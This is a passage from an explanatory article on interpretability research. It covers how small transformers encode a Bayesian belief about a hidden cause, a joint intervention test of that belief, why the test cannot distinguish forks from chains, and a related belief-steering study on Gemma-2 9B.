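A mechanism inferred from averages and regressions could still be wrong about what the transformer uses. To check, Mohammadpour and Franke added some number of units to the belief coordinate, where one unit is the natural size of the belief after a single effect. They did this just after the useful attention layer, then read the output log-odds of the cause, $\Lambda_X$, and of the effect that hadn't yet appeared, $\Lambda_Z$. They call this a joint dependency intervention because the same belief should determine both log-odds.

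The relation that Bayes' rule imposes takes a few lines to derive. If $b$ is the belief that the cause is positive, the unseen effect is positive with probability

$$P(Z = +) = pb + (1 - p)(1 - b)$$

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

$$2P(Z = +) - 1 = (2p - 1)(2b - 1)$$

A probability $q$ with log-odds $\Lambda$ equals $e^\Lambda/(e^\Lambda + 1)$, so $2q - 1$ equals $(e^\Lambda - 1)/(e^\Lambda + 1)$, which is the hyperbolic tangent of $\Lambda/2$. Substituting this on both sides gives

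$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Lambda_Z}{2}\right) = (2p - 1)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Lambda_X}{2}\right)$$

With p = 0.8 and one positive effect, the log-odds of the cause are 1.39, and tanh(1.39/2) is 0.6. Multiplying this by 2p − 1, which is also 0.6, gives 0.36. The probability is then (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, which matches the figure in the opening section.

The next table shows what an exact Bayesian predictor would output after one positive effect in the same context, if each unit moved the cause's log-odds by λ.

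| Units added | Log-odds of the cause | Belief in the cause | Chance that the unseen effect is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The last column levels off because the probability of the unseen effect can't exceed 0.8, however certain the cause becomes. If a push raised both log-odds in proportion, a push of two units would raise the probability of the unseen effect to 0.91.

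After one effect, a unit push moved the cause's log-odds by slightly less than λ. After two effects, the same push moved them further, and the ratio between the two shifts was close to the accumulation gain measured on unaltered runs. This was also true in the held-out context. The unseen effect followed the tanh relation across the range of pushes, most closely in the context with p = 0.9.

A test that measures only the cause is much easier to pass. The output layer has a vector for every token, and adding the difference between the vectors for X = + and X = − to the stream will raise the log-odds of the cause whether or not the transformer has any belief about it. But there is no reason to expect this addition to change the log-odds of the unseen effect by the right amount. Once researchers have measured $\Lambda_X$, the surrogate's prediction for $\Lambda_Z$ has no adjustable parameters,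 because they chose p themselves when they built the data.

A direction could pass the joint test while only imitating a belief. Someone could build one by combining a push for the cause with a push for the unseen effect and tuning the proportions. The best protection against this is that Mohammadpour and Franke found their direction in the geometry of ordinary runs, without the kind of training that DAS uses.

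### Held-out beliefs that are too weak

With one effect in the held-out context, the transformers' belief about the cause matched the exact value, but with two agreeing effects it fell short of 2λ. The final normalisation changed too little between one effect and two, with σ² dropping only 67% as much as in the contexts with full training.

The 67% figure is for the drop in σ², and the belief falls short by less. In the idealised case, σ² drops from 1 to 0.25 and the gain is 2. A drop 67% as large leaves σ² at about 0.5, so the gain is about 1.4. With p = 0.8, the log-odds of the cause are then 1.96 instead of 2.77, and the belief is 0.88 instead of 0.94.

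Mohammadpour and Franke looked for a single component that caused the shortfall and didn't find one. They wrote σ² as a sum of terms for the sizes of the embeddings and the outputs of the two attention layers and two MLPs, plus a term for how well each pair aligns. The sizes were nearly the same in held-out and trained contexts. The shortfall came from several small misalignments between components, presumably because training did nothing to align them for cases the transformer never had to answer.

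The Bayesian network can't account for this, because it predicts 2λ in every context. The mechanism would better forecast a transformer's output on the held-out cases, by multiplying the belief coordinate by the measured gain. Mohammadpour and Franke call their finding "genuine Bayesian inference for the task". That seems fair for the contexts with full training, but in the held-out context it is an approximation that gets the direction right and underestimates the amount.

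### Why the test can't settle the arrows

The data came from a fork, Y ← X → Z, but the experiment would have turned out the same if they had come from a chain, Y → X → Z. The opening section gave one example of a fork and a chain with the same joint probabilities. By the definition of conditional probability, every fork has such a chain:

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x) = P(x, y)\,P(z \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)\,P(z \mid x)$$

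The left-hand side is the fork and the right-hand side is the chain. They are equal even when the probabilities are not symmetric. Suppose X is positive with probability 0.3, and Y agrees with X with probability 0.8. Then Y is positive with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and X is positive given Y = + with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. A chain that starts from Y with those two numbers gives the same probability of both being positive, 0.24, because changing the tables in this way leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

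Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs can represent the same distributions exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. The fork, the chain and the reversed chain Z → X → Y all link X to Y and X to Z, and none has a collider. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that no set of independence tests can tell these three graphs apart.

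The collider Y → X ← Z, by contrast, makes Y and Z independent. If each is positive half the time, both would be positive 25% of the time, compared with 34% in the fork with p = 0.8. Mohammadpour and Franke's transformers clearly learned that one effect helps predict the other until the cause is known, so their predictions rule out a collider.

The joint dependency intervention can't separate the remaining three graphs. It adds units to the belief coordinate in the transformer, whereas do(Y = +), which can separate them, acts on the process behind the data. The tanh relation depends only on the belief about X and the table for Z given X, which are the same in all three graphs. The embeddings can't separate the graphs either, because they only set X apart from Y and Z, as one would expect for the middle variable, and X is in the middle of all three. Mohammadpour and Franke accept that their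 set-up can't recover the cause's exact causal role.

More training on the same kind of data wouldn't change this. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that for almost any causal process there is a neural model that reproduces every observation but responds differently to interventions. The transformer would need other data, for example triplets in which someone had set an effect by hand, with an extra token to mark the intervention. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) describes a Bayesian model for a mixture of observed and altered data, with one network for each setting and parameters shared between them.

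A marked Y = + would distinguish the fork from the chain that starts at Y, and a marked Z = + would distinguish the fork from the reversed chain. To predict all these triplets well, a transformer would have to ignore a marked token in one case and use it in the other. Its belief coordinate could then show which graph it had learned.

### What carries over to larger models

Mohammadpour and Franke say their results do not transfer directly to large models. One obstacle is the way the count works, which may depend on there being exactly three variables. If N variables are equally spaced around their average, the average of n of them has length

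$$\sqrt{\frac{N - n}{n\,(N - 1)}}$$

With a cause and two effects, N is 3, and the two effects give a length of ½ and so a gain of 2, as Bayes' rule requires. With a cause and three effects, all three give the required gain of 3, but two of them give only 1.73 instead of 2. With ten effects, five of them give 2.9 instead of 5. A transformer with more evidence to combine would need another component to make up the difference, or a different method.

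Counting further also requires larger parameters. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and Shrestha (2026) calculated how large the parameters of a single attention layer must be to count up to L when the layer outputs the count as a number. The required size grows in proportion to L without normalisation, and to $L^{3/4}$ if a normalisation with a learned scale follows attention. Counting 16 times as far takes parameters 16 times as large in the first case and 8 times as large in the second. They hadn't expected normalisation to help, because it removes the magnitude that carries the count.

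In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's changing σ with a fixed number throughout all four sizes of GPT-2, one normalisation step at a time, with further training in between. A fixed number can't respond to how much evidence has arrived, yet the models' losses on one test set rose by only 0.03 to 0.1. So GPT-2 can make nearly all its predictions without this way of counting, at least after retraining. But the altered models were overconfident, and in GPT-2 Medium the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Normalisation therefore seems to help set GPT-2's confidence, as it does in the tiny transformers, though Baroni and colleagues trace part of the effect to a few neurons in the last layer and not to counting.

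The tiny transformers also had an unusual advantage because their hidden cause was often visible. It appeared as a token in every triplet, and they were trained directly to predict it except in the held-out cases. In ordinary text, a writer's mood or intention may shape every sentence without ever appearing as a word. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest studying causes that are never observed as a next step.

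Franke also worked on *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), which studies a cause of that kind with a much larger model. Gemma-2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, acts as a flight adviser. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. The hidden cause is how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers trained one copy of Gemma on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian adviser and another on the users' true choices. The Bayesian-trained copy agreed with the exact adviser 84% of the time and the other copy 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

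Linear probes could decode beliefs about the user from both copies, though more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. To change a belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 examples of a strong preference, such as for low prices, and blended the average into the residual stream. This had no effect at a single token and layer, and the recommendations changed only when the intervention covered 33 tokens and eight layers.

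The edit's score was the average of its accuracy on cases where the new belief should change the recommendation and its accuracy on cases where it shouldn't. The Bayesian-trained copy scored 0.77. The copy trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance, even though its beliefs were decodable. Random vectors of the same size changed almost no answers. In the Bayesian-trained copy's upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer had any effect.

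The researchers used the exact formula to compute the best flight from the decoded beliefs. For the Bayesian-trained copy, the result agreed with the Bayesian adviser 86% of the time, barely more than the 84% for the copy's own choices. For the other copy, it agreed 78% of the time, well above the 69% for that copy's own choices, so the copy contained information about the user that it wasn't fully using.

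This is good evidence that a belief can causally affect the output of a model about two million times the size of the tiny transformers. But the test is coarser than the joint test, because it checks whether the recommendation flips when it should, while the joint test checks whether two outputs move by the amounts Bayes' rule predicts. The result also gives no sign of a simple belief coordinate, since the edit had to be spread widely to work.

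Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted attention in the Bayesian-trained copy of Gemma so that it could either gather all the evidence at once or update from round to round. Its agreement with the exact adviser fell from 84% to 68% when it had to gather the evidence at once, and to 56% when it had to update each round. Gathering the evidence at once is the closer match to what Gemma does, but neither method explains all of it. This result loosely fits the tiny transformers, where the useful attention layer also gathers all the evidence at once.
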